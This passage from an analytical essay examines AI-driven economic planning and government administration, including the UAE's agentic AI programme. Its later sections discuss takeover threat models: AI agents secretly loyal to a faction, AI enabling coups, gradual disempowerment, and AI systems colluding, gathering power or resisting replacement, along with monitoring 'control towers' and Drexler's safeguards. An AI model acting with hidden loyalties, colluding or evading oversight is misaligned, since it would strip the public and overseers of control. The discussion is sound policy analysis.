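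The point about recording is sound. For example, no model can learn directly from the patients whom Sierra Leone's clinics turn away unrecorded. The Cosmos Institute is less convincing when it says that extra processing power does not affect the gap between the manager and a machine. A bank mostly needs to know whether the customer will repay, and it can check a model's predictions against what happens, so the model does not have to reach them the way the manager does.

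Planners could also avoid collecting everything by publishing shadow prices and letting local people act on what they know, as Dapprich and Greenwood suggest. A driver who knew the cost of a truck-hour could decide whether a detour was worthwhile without explaining the road to anyone. Planners would have to update the prices as conditions changed. The Soviet economist Nikolai Fedorenko once joked that a fully checked plan for the following year would be ready in 30,000 years, with the help of computers. Paul Cockshott, extrapolating from small test economies, now projects that calculating a five-year plan for 200 million products would take 22 minutes. At that speed planners could recalculate every day, though they would still need fresh data.

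Mises's and Hayek's followers disagree about which argument is fundamental. In a postscript to Mises's essay, Joseph Salerno argues that Mises proved a socialist economy literally impossible, because even a planner who knew every local fact would be unable to calculate. Boettke and Candela instead treat Mises and Hayek as raising a single "knowledge problem" about how people find out what things are worth.

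If Salerno is right, no amount of data could make planning work, but he then has to explain why the depot's planner can calculate costs without a market in trucks. On the other reading, whether planning can work depends much more on what AI can find out. Martinelli (2024) suggests in *An Agent-Based Approach to the Limits of Economic Planning* that the debate has reopened because neither man clearly proved that planning is impossible in principle. Hayek's own essay supports this, since he called it "just conceptually possible" that one fully informed mind could match the market.

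### Products that nobody has tried

Some facts do not exist until someone acts. In 1979 Akio Morita, a co-founder of Sony, launched the Walkman over the objections of the rest of the company. Sony's surveys had found no demand for a tape player that couldn't record, even a portable one. The Cosmos Institute argues that the product partly created the demand, because people wanted one only once it existed.

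The economist Don Lavoie put this process at the centre of the debate in his 1985 book *Rivalry and Central Planning*. *The Socialist Calculation Debate*, by Boettke, Candela and Truitt, recounts his view that Mises and Hayek had talked past Lange in the 1930s. Lange asked how a planner could find the right prices for known products and methods. Mises and Hayek, as Lavoie read them, were describing a contest in which rival firms discover which products and methods are worth having. Boettke and Candela conclude that computing cannot replace that contest. Losses matter as much as profits in this process. When a restaurant fails, other owners learn from it and the building becomes available for another use.

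Israel Kirzner, another Austrian economist, gave a smaller example. A mother with a crying child pays a salesman five dollars for a colourful toy, then sees that it is only marbles in a clear plastic container, which she could have made at home for less than a dollar. She had all the facts but lacked what Kirzner called alertness, the ability to notice what they implied.

Our planner might do well here. With unlimited computing it could search every combination of household objects, provided it could recognise a good toy. The Walkman is harder, but a market was not necessarily the only way to find it. Morita had seen people take large stereos to the beach and play music in their cars. An AI that studied what people did, instead of asking them what they wanted, might have noticed the same thing. Morita was also a senior executive who overruled his colleagues, much as a planner could. The market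 helped mainly afterwards, when sales showed that he was right.

Planners can run experiments too, and Cottrell and Cockshott's "innovation budget" would pay for them. Dapprich and Greenwood describe how planners could use the results. Shoppers would pay with tokens that, unlike money, do not circulate. The planner would adjust token prices by trial and error, much as Lange's board would. It would then compare each price with the product's cost, measured in shadow prices, and make more of the products that sold above cost. This would work for new products as well as existing ones, once somebody had decided to put them on sale.

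Robert Murphy, an Austrian-school critic, objects that planners would have to consider infinitely many possible products, including holidays on Mars. Cottrell, Cockshott and Greg Michaelson answer that markets don't do this either, because there are only so many entrepreneurs and each can consider only so many ideas.

Markets and planners differ more seriously in who can start a trial and who has to end one. In a market, an inventor can ask an eleventh investor after ten have refused, and a bad product disappears when its backers run out of money. A planner would have to fund some ideas that it expected to fail and close projects that its own officials liked. Better AI should reduce the number of trials needed, because good forecasts rule out more bad ideas in advance, but it can't eliminate the need for trials. The argument from discovery therefore strongly supports having many independent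 experimenters, although it is less clear that private owners must employ them all.

### Reasons to misreport

The depot has six cold-storage places. Suppose its manager reports five, because a spare place makes her job easier when a delivery comes late. The best plan is now 3.5 medicine loads and 0.75 food loads, worth 20.5 instead of 21. The planner has calculated correctly, so a faster computer would give the same answer. Nothing in the plan's results reveals the spare place, whereas if she had claimed seven places, some of the food would not have fitted and she would have had to explain why.

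If the planner serves the most urgent requests first, every hospital has a reason to call its requests urgent. Soviet planners created an even worse incentive, according to the economist Yuri Maltsev, who worked at the Soviet Academy of Sciences. In his foreword to Mises's essay, he recalls that they set an enterprise's planned profit as a percentage of its costs, so the more it spent, the more profit it made. Supporters of planning acknowledge the problem. Boettke and Candela quote two of them, Cockshott and Cottrell, as writing that planners need "the right measures and incentives" as well as hardware and software.

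Mechanism design is the branch of economics that looks for rules under which people do best by telling the truth. Boettke and colleagues list its progress among the reasons why many intellectuals again question the case against planning. An obvious rule for the depot is to pay the manager the shadow price of each place she reports, perhaps in credits that she can spend. That price is 0.5 whether she reports five places or six. But if she reports only three, cold storage becomes the sole bottleneck and its shadow price jumps to 5. A better rule pays her the value of the whole plan, less a fixed charge of, say, 20:

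| Places reported | Value of best plan | Pay at the shadow price | Pay at plan value less 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 21 | 3 | 1 |
| 5 | 20.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 15 | 15 | −5 |

Under the first rule, she earns five times as much by hiding half the cold store. Under the second, she gains 0.5 by reporting the sixth place, which is exactly what that place adds to the plan. She will still hide it if keeping it spare is worth more than 0.5 to her, but then it may be better left empty.

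Under the second rule, the planner must already know roughly how big the depot is to set the charge. If the depot had only three places, an honest manager would owe 5 and would probably quit. Without a charge, the planner would have to pay her 21. The plan is also worthless without trucks, so the planner would have to pay the truck manager 21 as well, a total of 42 for a plan worth 21.

Economists have proved that some conflict of this kind is unavoidable. Suppose a buyer and a seller each privately know what an item is worth to them. Under standard conditions, no voluntary rule can guarantee every worthwhile trade between them without money from outside. This applies to markets too. A private owner of the region's only cold store would also profit by holding back space. Competition reduces the problem, because with 20 similar depots, one owner who held back a few places would barely change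 the price.

Rules that reward honest reporting also have practical limits. No rule can make people report what they do not know or cannot express. Managers can collude to mislead the planner. Even a well-designed payment may not persuade them to answer honestly if an honest answer this year brings a harder target next year.

AI makes some lies pointless. A depot manager can't misstate the number of cold-storage places, for example, if a camera can count them. A planner would find it much harder to measure how hard the manager could work, or how much a family would give up for a treatment. Measurement also gives people a reason to improve the number instead of the thing it measures. Zou (2025), in *AI, Central Planning, and Hayek's Knowledge Problem*, lists such "metric gaming" and surveillance among the problems of comprehensive AI planning. The planner could replace the depot manager with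 a system that gains nothing from a spare place, but the hospitals would still want more than their share.

### Predicting other AIs

Hospitals, firms and households would probably have their own AI agents, which would learn how the planner responds to requests and change what they ask for accordingly. The planner would then have to predict the requests of agents that anticipate its decisions.

Suppose the planner forecasts how many loads of saline a hospital will order, and the hospital's agent sees the forecast, x. If the agent responds by ordering 12 − x/2 loads, a forecast of 8 is correct, because 12 − 4 = 8. But if the agent always orders one load more than the forecast, every forecast is wrong, no matter how powerful the planner's computer is.

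*The Incompleteness of Central Planning* (Nguyen, 2024) presents a general version of this argument, drawing on earlier work by Wolpert and by Koppl and Rosser. A planner is part of the economy it wants to forecast, so a complete forecast would have to include its own future decisions and everyone's reactions to them. Nguyen concludes that such a forecast is impossible even if the past completely determines the future.

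This rules out a perfect planner, but a planner could still do well with approximate forecasts. Traders also have to predict one another, and markets function even though those predictions are often wrong. Nguyen goes further, arguing from Kurt Gödel's theorems on the limits of formal proof that no machine can replace the human mind in such calculations. That conclusion does not follow from the theorems, and in a passage Nguyen quotes, Gödel left open the possibility of a machine equal to human mathematical intuition.

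In practice, better AI for the planner may also mean better AI for everyone it deals with. A hospital's AI agent could get better at exaggerating its needs as quickly as the planner gets better at detecting the exaggeration. More capable AI therefore weakens this argument only if the planner's systems stay well ahead of everyone else's.

### Planning inside a market

Zou accepts much of the case for AI planning, agreeing that AI improves prediction, logistics and coordination, and so strengthens planning inside firms, platforms and governments. But Zou argues that such planning works best within a competitive economy guided by prices. Zou relies mainly on the arguments about discovery and incentives, which better AI does little to weaken. Computing has already answered much of Mises's argument about costs, and better data are steadily weakening Hayek's argument about scattered facts. But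 people will still have to try new products to find out whether they sell, and those who want a larger share of resources will still have reasons to mislead whoever allocates them.

In *The economic institutions of artificial intelligence*, Davidson (2024) explains why successful planning inside a firm does not carry over to a whole economy. A head office can plan because it can use prices from outside markets to value its inputs and products. Mises had made the same point about state and municipal enterprises, which could keep meaningful accounts because private trade surrounded them. Some Marxist economists point to Walmart and Amazon as planned economies that work. Both companies show that planning can succeed on a very large scale when prices already exist, but they are weaker evidence that it could succeed without them.

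Competition also limits the damage from a bad plan. A company that plans badly loses customers to its rivals, and its staff and buildings can move to other uses. A single planner for the whole economy has no rivals to compare itself with. The Cosmos Institute adds that an entrepreneur who bets wrongly loses his own capital, whereas a society that dismantled its price system would be making a collective bet it could not reverse. That claim is too strong, since former communist countries did bring markets back, though many of them found the transition long and painful.

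In July 2026 the AI company Thinking Machines applied Hayek's argument to its own industry in *The Future Worth Building Is Human*. It argues that central planning fails because productive knowledge is tacit, local and fleeting, not because planners lack intelligence. It sees the same weakness in AI that a few laboratories train centrally and then stop updating. It wants organisations to train their own models and keep adapting them as their staff learn. It allows exceptions for chess and mathematics, where the goal is fixed and there are no hidden local facts. It contrasts these with Toyota, which brought expert craftsmen back onto its automated production lines in 2014 so that they would have the knowledge to teach the machines.

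DBx (2026), on the economics blog Café Hayek, quoted the statement with approval and added that AI can no more replace markets than an abacus can. That comparison fits Lange's computer better than current AI, since an abacus cannot read a driver's message or watch a cold store. Thinking Machines has a commercial interest in the argument, because it builds tools for customising models. Its statement is mainly about who should train AI, which is a separate question from who should allocate goods. A central planner could run a different model in every depot, each trained by the local staff, and still decide every allocation itself.

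## The case for AI in public administration

Governments already allocate a great deal without market prices. Officials apply rules to case files to decide who gets a disability benefit, which factory an inspector visits and whose building permit comes first. Much of the argument about prices therefore does not apply here, although applicants still have reasons to exaggerate. Supporters of AI in government think software could apply the rules faster and more evenly than officials do.

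### Comparison with real officials

Coglianese and Lai (2022), in *Assessing Automated Administration*, argue that an agency should compare AI with its existing human administration, which is far from perfect. People get tired, forget things and favour evidence that confirms what they already believe. Research they cite found that the sentences judges give vary with the defendant's race. Decisions on US disability benefits also differ markedly from one official to another, so two people with the same illness can get different answers.

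They also list famous government failures, including the Challenger launch and the Bay of Pigs invasion, though they do not claim that AI would have prevented them. These are poor examples for their case, because each was a one-off decision and machine learning needs many similar decisions to learn from. Their argument is much stronger for routine work. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics, for instance, uses AI to categorise reports of workplace injuries from more than 200,000 businesses.

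Two estimates suggest large gains. In one, environmental regulators who used machine learning to choose which sites to inspect for water pollution could find up to seven times as many violators. In the other, courts that used an algorithm for bail decisions could jail up to 42% fewer people with no rise in crime. Both are projections, not results from agencies that adopted these methods. The bail researchers had to estimate what jailed defendants would have done if released. Factories might pollute more once they learned that the algorithm rarely selected sites like theirs.

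Consistency is an advantage, but it changes who suffers from mistakes. Suppose 50 officials each decide 1,000 cases a year and get 8% of them wrong, each in their own way. Together they make 4,000 wrong decisions. A single automated system that gets 4% wrong makes only 2,000, but these may all fall on one group, such as applicants who are paid in cash and have patchy records. If that group has 4,000 people, half of them get the wrong decision. However, such a pattern is easier to spot than 50 people's separate habits, and one correction fixes it for everyone. Coglianese and Lai point out that retraining a large staff is harder. The pattern can still persist if nobody looks for it, as happened in several benefit scandals.

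Speed and opening hours also matter, so a chatbot with some faults may still serve people better than a telephone line that keeps them waiting for hours. Supporters would also pay some benefits without an application, because long forms tend to exclude people who are ill, busy or bad at paperwork, some of whom need the money most. A government that already records births and incomes could start paying child benefit when a child is born.

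### When a task is ready for automation

Coglianese and Lai set four preconditions for handing a task to machine learning:

1. **Resources.** The agency needs the money, expertise, computing power and security to build the system, test it, maintain it and oversee it.
2. **A precise goal.** "Be fair" is too vague to optimise. The agency might have to specify that approvals should match each group's share of applicants, and how much accuracy it would give up to achieve that. Coglianese and Lai say that it needs direction from statute and input from the public on such trade-offs.
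3. **Data.** There must be many digital records of similar cases. Paper files are no use, and two databases may be no use together if they lack a common identifier for each person.
4. **External validity.** The records must resemble the cases that the system will face. An economic forecast that works in ordinary years may fail in a pandemic. Human judgment may fail then too, so the system only has to cope better than people would.

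None of these has to be met perfectly, but Coglianese and Lai advise against automation where any of them is badly lacking. Language models have made the second and third easier to satisfy since 2022, because they can read a scanned letter and follow instructions in ordinary language. But an agency that simply tells a model to be fair leaves the definition of fairness to the model.

Even if a task passes, AI still has to do it better than the present arrangement does. Coglianese and Lai would compare the two on how well they do the job, how they treat the people they serve and how they affect everyone else. These criteria can conflict. A postal service might accept a few more misrouted letters in return for much cheaper sorting, but a safety regulator should not accept more errors on an offshore oil rig to save money.

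### The United Arab Emirates programme

The United Arab Emirates has gone furthest in turning this case into policy. On 23 April 2026 its prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid, announced that half of government sectors, services and operations would move to "agentic AI" within two years. He called AI an "executive partner" that could carry out a series of actions without human intervention, according to the state news agency WAM's *Mohammed bin Rashid reveals new UAE government framework to deploy Agentic AI* (2026). He has also described a government that serves people "around the clock", as Gulf News' *Sheikh Mohammed reviews progress of project to deploy Agentic AI* reports.

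In May the cabinet required each ministry and federal body to form a team under its minister or head, set its own targets and choose indicators to measure the change. It also approved a first list of services to convert and a plan to train 80,000 employees, according to WAM's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves roles, responsibilities framework* (2026).

The first four agents, announced two days later, sound much less independent than the prime minister's description. The National's *UAE launches first batch of AI agents to aid tax audits* (2026) explains what each one does:

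- The procurement agent supports the teams that buy goods and services for the state.
- The tax agent helps to verify and review data for audits.
- The customer service agent finds information for the staff who answer the public.
- The technical support agent manages IT services and helps technicians solve problems.

Most of this AI assists staff. It also assists ministers, who still make the decisions. The UAE cabinet now has an "AI Advisor" made up of 32 specialised assistants, which analyse proposed policies and laws, compare them with past cabinet decisions and make recommendations, according to The National's *Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid announces AI curriculum for all schools in UAE* (2026).

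In November the cabinet approved FedAI, a shared platform on which federal bodies will build and run their agents. They can reuse one another's work and use outside AI models through a single secure gateway. The first 17 partners include the Emirati company G42, Microsoft, Google, Amazon Web Services, IBM and Oracle, according to the newspaper Emarat Al Youm. Sharing should cut costs, but it could also make FedAI hard for ministries to replace.

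Every federal agent must also connect to a "control tower" that logs each of its actions and the reasoning behind it. Omar Al Olama, the minister of state for AI, described the system in Gulf News' *Every federal AI agent will be monitored*. AI systems and people continuously check that no agent has exceeded its authority. Al Olama compares the planned permissions to those in a bank, where staff have different limits and one person checks a transaction that another has prepared. If an agent harms a citizen, he says, the institution that deployed it is responsible. It is less clear whether logs and reviewers are enough to control a more capable system.

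### Which services the government excludes

Before setting the target, officials sorted services by how much harm a wrong decision could do. Al Olama says about 70% can use AI to some extent. The government is not considering the other 30% for now because the risk of a mistake is higher than it will accept. He counts simple document renewals among the safer tasks and calls any effect on a person's livelihood "a red line".

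Because officials consider only 70% of services suitable, converting half of all services would mean converting about 71% of the suitable ones. But Sky News Arabia describes the target as half of "eligible" operations and services. If "eligible" means the suitable 70%, the target falls to 35% of the total. The difficulty also depends on which services officials count, since a rarely used renewal is much easier to convert than a service that thousands of people rely on every day.

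A strict red line would exclude many decisions about benefits, where inconsistent officials can do serious harm. An agent could instead approve clear cases automatically and pass every doubtful one to a person, so that only a person could refuse a payment. The government would still have to catch wrong payments, and recovering money that a family has already spent can also harm the family.

Abu Dhabi already comes close to providing some services without an application. Its TAMM platform automatically renews certain licences and medical appointments, as WAM's *UAE harnesses AI to deliver proactive, autonomous government services* (2026) describes. These renewals are easier than paying a new benefit, because the government already has a record of the licence or appointment.

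### Targets and reported results

The national programme is still at an early stage. Its first phase covered training, surveying services and setting priorities, and the ministries' projects had yet to be launched in September, according to WAM's *Ministerial Council for Artificial Intelligence and Development reviews Second Phase* (2026). WAM's *UAE builds future through innovation, infrastructure development* (2026) reports that the government had deployed around 140 AI assistants on another platform, GovAI, by 1 December. Mira, an assistant meant to give the public a single point of access to federal services, is due in March 2027.

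The strategy the UAE cabinet approved in November aims to cut the time for government operations by at least half and to improve the "quality and accuracy" of outputs by 90%, according to WAM's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge* (2026). The second target means little unless officials know how many errors they make now. If 90% of decisions are already right, accuracy cannot rise by 90%, though errors could fall by 90%, from ten in every hundred decisions to one.

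Some offices have reported results. WAM's *Ministry of Industry and Advanced Technology harnesses agentic AI* (2026) reports that the federal ministry has prepared 19 services for Mira. WAM's *DEWA transforms 100% of services into agentic AI-powered services in five months* (2026) covers Dubai's electricity and water utility, which belongs to the emirate rather than the federal government.

| Office | What it measured | Reported change |
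|---|---|---|
| Industry ministry | Time to process some transactions | From 5 days to 5 minutes |
| Industry ministry | Time to prepare a customs exemption application | From 15 minutes to 1 minute |
| Industry ministry | Form fields for customers to complete | From 275 to 0 |
| Dubai utility | Incomplete refund applications | Down 63% |
| Dubai utility | Time to approve drawings for infrastructure projects | Down 95% |

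These are large improvements in speed and convenience, but they are not all due to AI. The industry ministry has been developing its services since 2021 and merged 15 related ones into a single process, which would have saved time even without an AI agent. It also reports saving 14,600 staff hours a year, roughly the work of eight full-time employees. None of the figures measures how many decisions were correct before or after the change, and all of them come from the offices that ran the projects.

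### A narrower use in Virginia

In July 2025, Virginia Governor Glenn Youngkin signed Executive Order 51, which launched a review of the state's regulations and official guidance. An AI tool scans them for text that contradicts the law, repeats other rules or could be shorter, and officials decide what to change.

Virginia did have a baseline, because agencies had counted their regulatory requirements and were already working to cut them by 25%. When Youngkin announced the order, his office reported a 26.8% cut, but agencies had made it before the AI review began, so it is not evidence that the tool works. The count also falls by the same amount whether an agency removes a duplicate form or a useful safety check.

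Virginia's broader use of AI has since drawn criticism from inside the state. Mirshahi (2026) reports in *Virginia IT agency is ‘falling short’ in AI oversight, state watchdog warns* that a watchdog report found unclear rules and no guidance on assessing AI's risks. Radio IQ's *Delegate* (2026) reports that the legislature's research commission recommended an acceptable-use policy for state employees, because it is hard to hold them accountable for misuse without one. Virginia's AI programme is much less ambitious than the UAE's, but people outside the programme are scrutinising it publicly.

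### Does an adoption target reward the wrong thing?

Faster processing does not necessarily lead to better decisions. A target for adoption adds to the problem because managers can meet it by installing agents even if they do not help.

The UAE's incentives make this a reasonable worry. When Sheikh Mohammed announced the programme, he said the government would assess ministers and directors partly on how quickly they adopted it. The government's target is to convert 50% of services. Zawya's *UAE's new government work model to deploy Agentic AI in public services* reports that the Ministry of Cabinet Affairs and the Presidential Court have each set a target of 75% and created awards for their three best agents. The Dubai utility presented the conversion of all 21 of its services as an achievement in itself.

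Officials reply that they do look at quality. The National's *Half of UAE government services to be powered by AI* reports that Sheikh Mohammed's criteria included "quality of implementation", and Al Olama says the government judges success by whether people's lives improve. Mohammed bin Talia, who leads the project's work on services, says his team measures whether an assistant completes what the customer wanted, not how many messages it exchanges. The design guide launched at the same event requires agents to get the customer's approval before acting. It also lets customers object or make corrections, and provides for staff to take over difficult cases, according to Khaleej Times' *UAE launches unified guide for designing government services powered by Agentic AI* (2026). In October the government opened a laboratory to test services with customers before launch.

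These safeguards are sensible, and excluding 30% of services suggests that adoption is not being pursued regardless of the risks. But an agent can complete a service and still make the wrong decision. If it approves an unsafe building, the applicant may well be pleased, but the people who later live there are at risk. A better test would be to have experienced officials decide a random sample of cases again without seeing the first decision, both before and after the switch to AI. This would also provide the comparison that Coglianese and Lai ask for, because an agency must know how many mistakes its staff make to know whether AI makes fewer.

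### If the administrator were superintelligent

The case would be much stronger for a superintelligent administrator that had proved accurate in such tests. It would not get tired, and it might need far fewer past cases to judge an unusual one. The UAE's excluded 30% would probably shrink, because officials excluded those services over the risk of mistakes. If the system wrongly refused one person for every ten whom officials wrongly refused, keeping officials in charge would need a very good reason, because nine more people would lose what the law entitles them to.

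Accuracy could count even more under US law. Courts decide how much process the government owes someone by weighing what the person stands to lose, the risk of error and the burden on the government. Coglianese and Lai think an accurate and efficient system would pass that test easily. They suggest that courts might one day require agencies to use algorithms.

But accuracy alone does not give a system the right to decide. Estlund calls this mistaken inference the "expert/boss fallacy". A tax inspector's assessment is binding, even when it is wrong, until someone overturns it, because the law gives that power to the office. Coglianese and Lai's argument also depends on legal authority. They think an agency may lawfully delegate decisions to an algorithm partly because people set its objective, and they expect those people to answer to the public. Even an excellent record would not settle whether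 ministers, a legislature or the courts should decide how much to delegate to a superintelligence, or whether someone who prefers a human hearing has a right to one.

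## The case against concentrating control

Some critics worry about who would control a superintelligent administrator, though they would accept that it could make fewer mistakes than officials do. Whoever runs the system that allocates saline can also withhold it from hospitals in a hostile city, and a more accurate system would let them do so more precisely.

Control over allocation could become concentrated in three ways. Someone could seize it. The public could lose influence gradually, without anyone planning it, as institutions stop needing people's work and taxes. Or users could come to depend on a shared system that its supplier, or a government, can switch off. A safeguard against one may do nothing about the others. For example, rules that prevent a coup will not stop a supplier from doubling its price.

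### Rulers who no longer need staff

Even dictators need soldiers to fight, civil servants to carry out decisions and workers to keep the economy running. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that this dependence on others spreads power through society and that advanced AI could end it.

Suppose a president orders officials to stop food aid to a region that voted against him. Clerks might leak the order or resign, and some drivers might deliver the food anyway. If AI agents processed the claims and drove the trucks, the order would take effect unless someone had designed them to refuse it.

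Forethought identifies three conditions that would make a seizure of power more likely:

- AI staff openly obey one leader. A government might train its agents to follow both the law and the head of state without settling which comes first.
- AI staff are secretly loyal to someone. They would appear to serve a ministry while working for, say, an executive at the company that built them.
- A few people have exclusive use of the most capable AI. They could then outplan everyone else, including the auditors who are supposed to check them.

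All three require AI far beyond what existed in early 2025, when Forethought judged that secret loyalties would be very difficult to put into a prominent model without anyone noticing. The first two also require institutions to give AI a large role. Even an AI that reliably follows instructions would be dangerous if a would-be dictator were giving them.

An allocation system cannot use armed force, but someone who used one to control salaries, fuel and medicine could reward supporters and wear down opponents. Although Forethought is mainly concerned with armed force, it also warns that loyal AI in civilian government could help a leader target opponents and eventually remove the remaining limits on his power.

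### Institutions that no longer need the public

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe how people could lose control without anyone plotting to take it. They argue that institutions serve people both because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and because institutions need people. States rely on citizens for taxes, administration and defence, and firms rely on people as workers and customers.

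In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, and about 60% of national income has gone to labour for over a century. If AI did most of the work, wages would shrink, and so would the spending that guides what firms produce. A state that taxed AI companies instead of workers would have less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them.

Kulveit and colleagues compare this future to "rentier states", which live on income such as oil revenue. These governments need less from taxpayers and can use the money to keep the army and the elite loyal. Many other states needed skilled workers and willing soldiers, which gave them a reason to build schools and extend political rights.

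People's loss of influence could be hard to notice because services might improve at the same time. A government run largely by AI could have less corruption and shorter queues. Politicians would still vote on the health budget, but they would rely on AI to draft it and to explain what the law allows. In a worse outcome, AI-run businesses would outbid people for land and energy, making even necessities hard to afford.

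Kulveit and colleagues point out that the obvious remedy, taxing the AI companies and giving the money to the public, would move the problem from the companies to the state. Citizens who live on state payments have less power over the state, because it has power over their income. Even a fair payment system would therefore need protection from whoever controlled the state.

But labour and taxes cannot be the only reasons governments serve people. Many governments spend heavily on pensioners, who do little paid work but vote in large numbers. Norway has remained a democracy despite its large oil revenues. It was already a democracy when it found the oil, which suggests that strong institutions can survive if they exist before the money arrives. That is a good reason to settle the rules for AI before AI does most of the work.

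Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment leave out resistance. They describe only feedback loops that make matters worse, whereas in history people have organised, fought back and sometimes reversed a trend. Kulveit and colleagues do consider why people would not notice and stop the process. They argue that companies would use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion, and that AI policing could make protest less effective. These arguments explain why resistance might fail but do not show that it would. Jedlička's objection is strongest for the early stages, when a strike by port workers could still halt the ports, and becomes weaker once machines can do their jobs.

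Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, whose model shows when AI favours central ownership, also expect economic centralisation to affect politics. They note that large firms can afford more lobbying, and cite research finding that US policy follows the wishes of economic elites and organised interests more closely than those of average citizens. Firms whose AI summarises the news or selects what people read can also influence public debate. A slower effect would come through education, if people saw less reason to learn skills that also help them take part in public life. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig do not think centralisation always causes political harm, which in their view depends more on whether those with power are accountable for how they use it.

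### Who can switch the system off

Dependence on a supplier has already caused trouble, without any plot or superintelligence. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered the AI company Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic disabled both models for every customer, including Americans, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It later explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time.

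The US government used export controls to restrict access to Anthropic's models because it feared that people could bypass their safeguards and use them for cyberattacks. It had never before used export controls to restrict access to an AI model. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said that a trusted partner had demonstrated a serious weakness and that Anthropic had refused either to fix it or to withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the method had revealed only minor software flaws, which other public models could also find. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the law professor Rozenshtein (2026) sets out both accounts and finds the legal basis plausible but the facts unclear.

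Two weeks later, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers (Fortune, 2026). Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the group consisted of over 100 US companies and federal agencies. Everyone else had to wait until 1 July, 19 days after the order.

A supply network that ran on these models could have had serious shortages. Suppose an AI agent built on Fable 5 orders a hospital's saline every day, deliveries take two days and the hospital keeps a week's stock. The last order placed before the shutdown arrives on 14 June, and the stock runs out at the end of 21 June. The next order, placed on 1 July, arrives on 3 July. The hospital goes 11 days without saline, even though the factory never stops making it.

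That is what would happen if nobody intervened. But Anthropic's other models kept working, and a hospital that had tested its agent on one of them could have switched within hours. Staff could also have phoned the supplier, if they still knew what to order. Sierra Leone's medicine software would probably have kept running, because a linear program does not need a language model, but it still depends on a server that somebody has to provide.

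The partial restoration was itself an allocation decision, because the government in effect chose which organisations would get their AI back first. The companies on the list were American, so a Canadian hospital that relied on Mythos 5 would have had to wait. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said such an episode can happen with "overreliance on certain models", according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026).

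Emil Michael, vice chair of the White House's AI task force, has said the government would probably use export controls against a company that does not "cooperate", according to the Cato Institute's *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*. In October the administration had still not published its framework for advanced models, and Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* that it was unclear even which models the framework covered.

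But an off switch is also a safeguard, because people would want someone to be able to quickly stop an AI system that began sending medicines to the wrong places. Anthropic itself says the government should be able to block unsafe models through a fair and transparent process set out in law. Rozenshtein also wants Congress to set standards for such decisions. The better objection is to a switch that officials can use without published rules, and to a network that has no backup when they use it.

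A supplier also has power over its users while the system is running. If switching systems would cost a hospital group $10 million, its supplier could raise the total price by almost that much before the group would save money by leaving. The supplier can also change its terms. Anthropic required 30-day storage of customer data with Fable 5 to help it investigate misuse, and acknowledged that this put it at a disadvantage with customers. A model update could be harder to notice. If it made ordering agents slightly more responsive to large hospitals, small hospitals across a country could lose out before anyone found the cause.

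### One fault, many users

A shared system can also fail everywhere at once by accident. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty software update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. These were less than 1% of all Windows machines, but airlines cancelled thousands of flights and some hospitals postponed operations. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but by then many computers could no longer start properly, and technicians had to repair them by hand.

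Sharing a system can be dangerous even if it fails no more often than separate ones would. Suppose ten depots each lose one day in 100 to software faults:

| Over 1,000 days | Ten unrelated systems | One shared system |
|---|---|---|
| Days of service lost, added across depots | about 100 | about 100 |
| Days when two or more depots fail together | about 4 | 10 |
| Days when all ten fail together | practically none | 10 |

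A depot that fails can nearly always get help from its neighbours if they run on unrelated systems, but if they all share one system, a single fault can disable them all at once. The same applies to deliberate faults. Forethought warns that if a government bought all its AI from one provider, a hidden loyalty or security weakness would be present in every department.

Buying from two companies helps only if their systems fail for different reasons. In early 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot took on an emotional and sometimes hostile personality called Sydney. Users posted their conversations with it online, and these became part of the training data for later models. Kulveit and colleagues report that a few lines of prompting can now produce similar behaviour in models from other companies. Sydney did little harm, but it shows how a quirk can spread between suppliers whose models are trained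 on the same internet text. A buyer therefore has to test whether two systems make the same mistakes.

### Dividing the work

Superintelligent AI could allocate resources without a single machine being in charge of everything. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Eric Drexler, an engineer who proposed a similar approach in a 2019 report, describes intelligence as a resource that people can apply to limited tasks. His model is large human projects such as spacecraft, which organisations build by dividing the work and checking it, even though no single person understands every part.

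In a saline shortage, his approach might work like this:

1. Several AI systems propose ways to share out the fluid, and others look for flaws in the proposals.
2. Officials choose a plan, with advice from AI systems that explain the trade-offs.
3. Separate systems carry out parts of the plan. One places orders within a fixed budget, for example, and another books trucks.
4. Other systems monitor the results, and officials revise the plan if necessary.

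In Drexler's design, each system has a limited job, so it has little reason to gather power or resist replacement. To address the risk that the systems might collude, he proposes giving them opposing roles, such as planner and critic, training them differently and restricting their communication. The design is sensible, but nobody has tested it with superintelligent components. Critics trained on the same data as the planners might also miss the same flaws.

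The design also restrains the AI more than it restrains the people in charge of it. A president who appointed all the officials in step 2 and bought every system from one loyal company could use this arrangement to starve a region. If the work is divided among machines, authority also needs to be divided among people.

### Dividing the authority

Forethought recommends that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers. For example, two providers might each handle saline allocation for half the hospitals and regularly practise taking over the other half. That would have helped in June 2026, when the order affected only one company, but it would not help if a government restricted every provider in its country. A hospital network could protect itself further by keeping a copy of a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) and running the model on its own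 computers. But then nobody could easily recall the model if it turned out to be dangerous.

Separate functions should also have separate systems. If one system handled tax, benefits and medicine, a hostile official could cut off a person's income and treatment with a single instruction. The UAE plans bank-style checks on its agents. Forethought proposes a similar separation for building AI, with different human teams in charge of different stages even after AI could do all the work.

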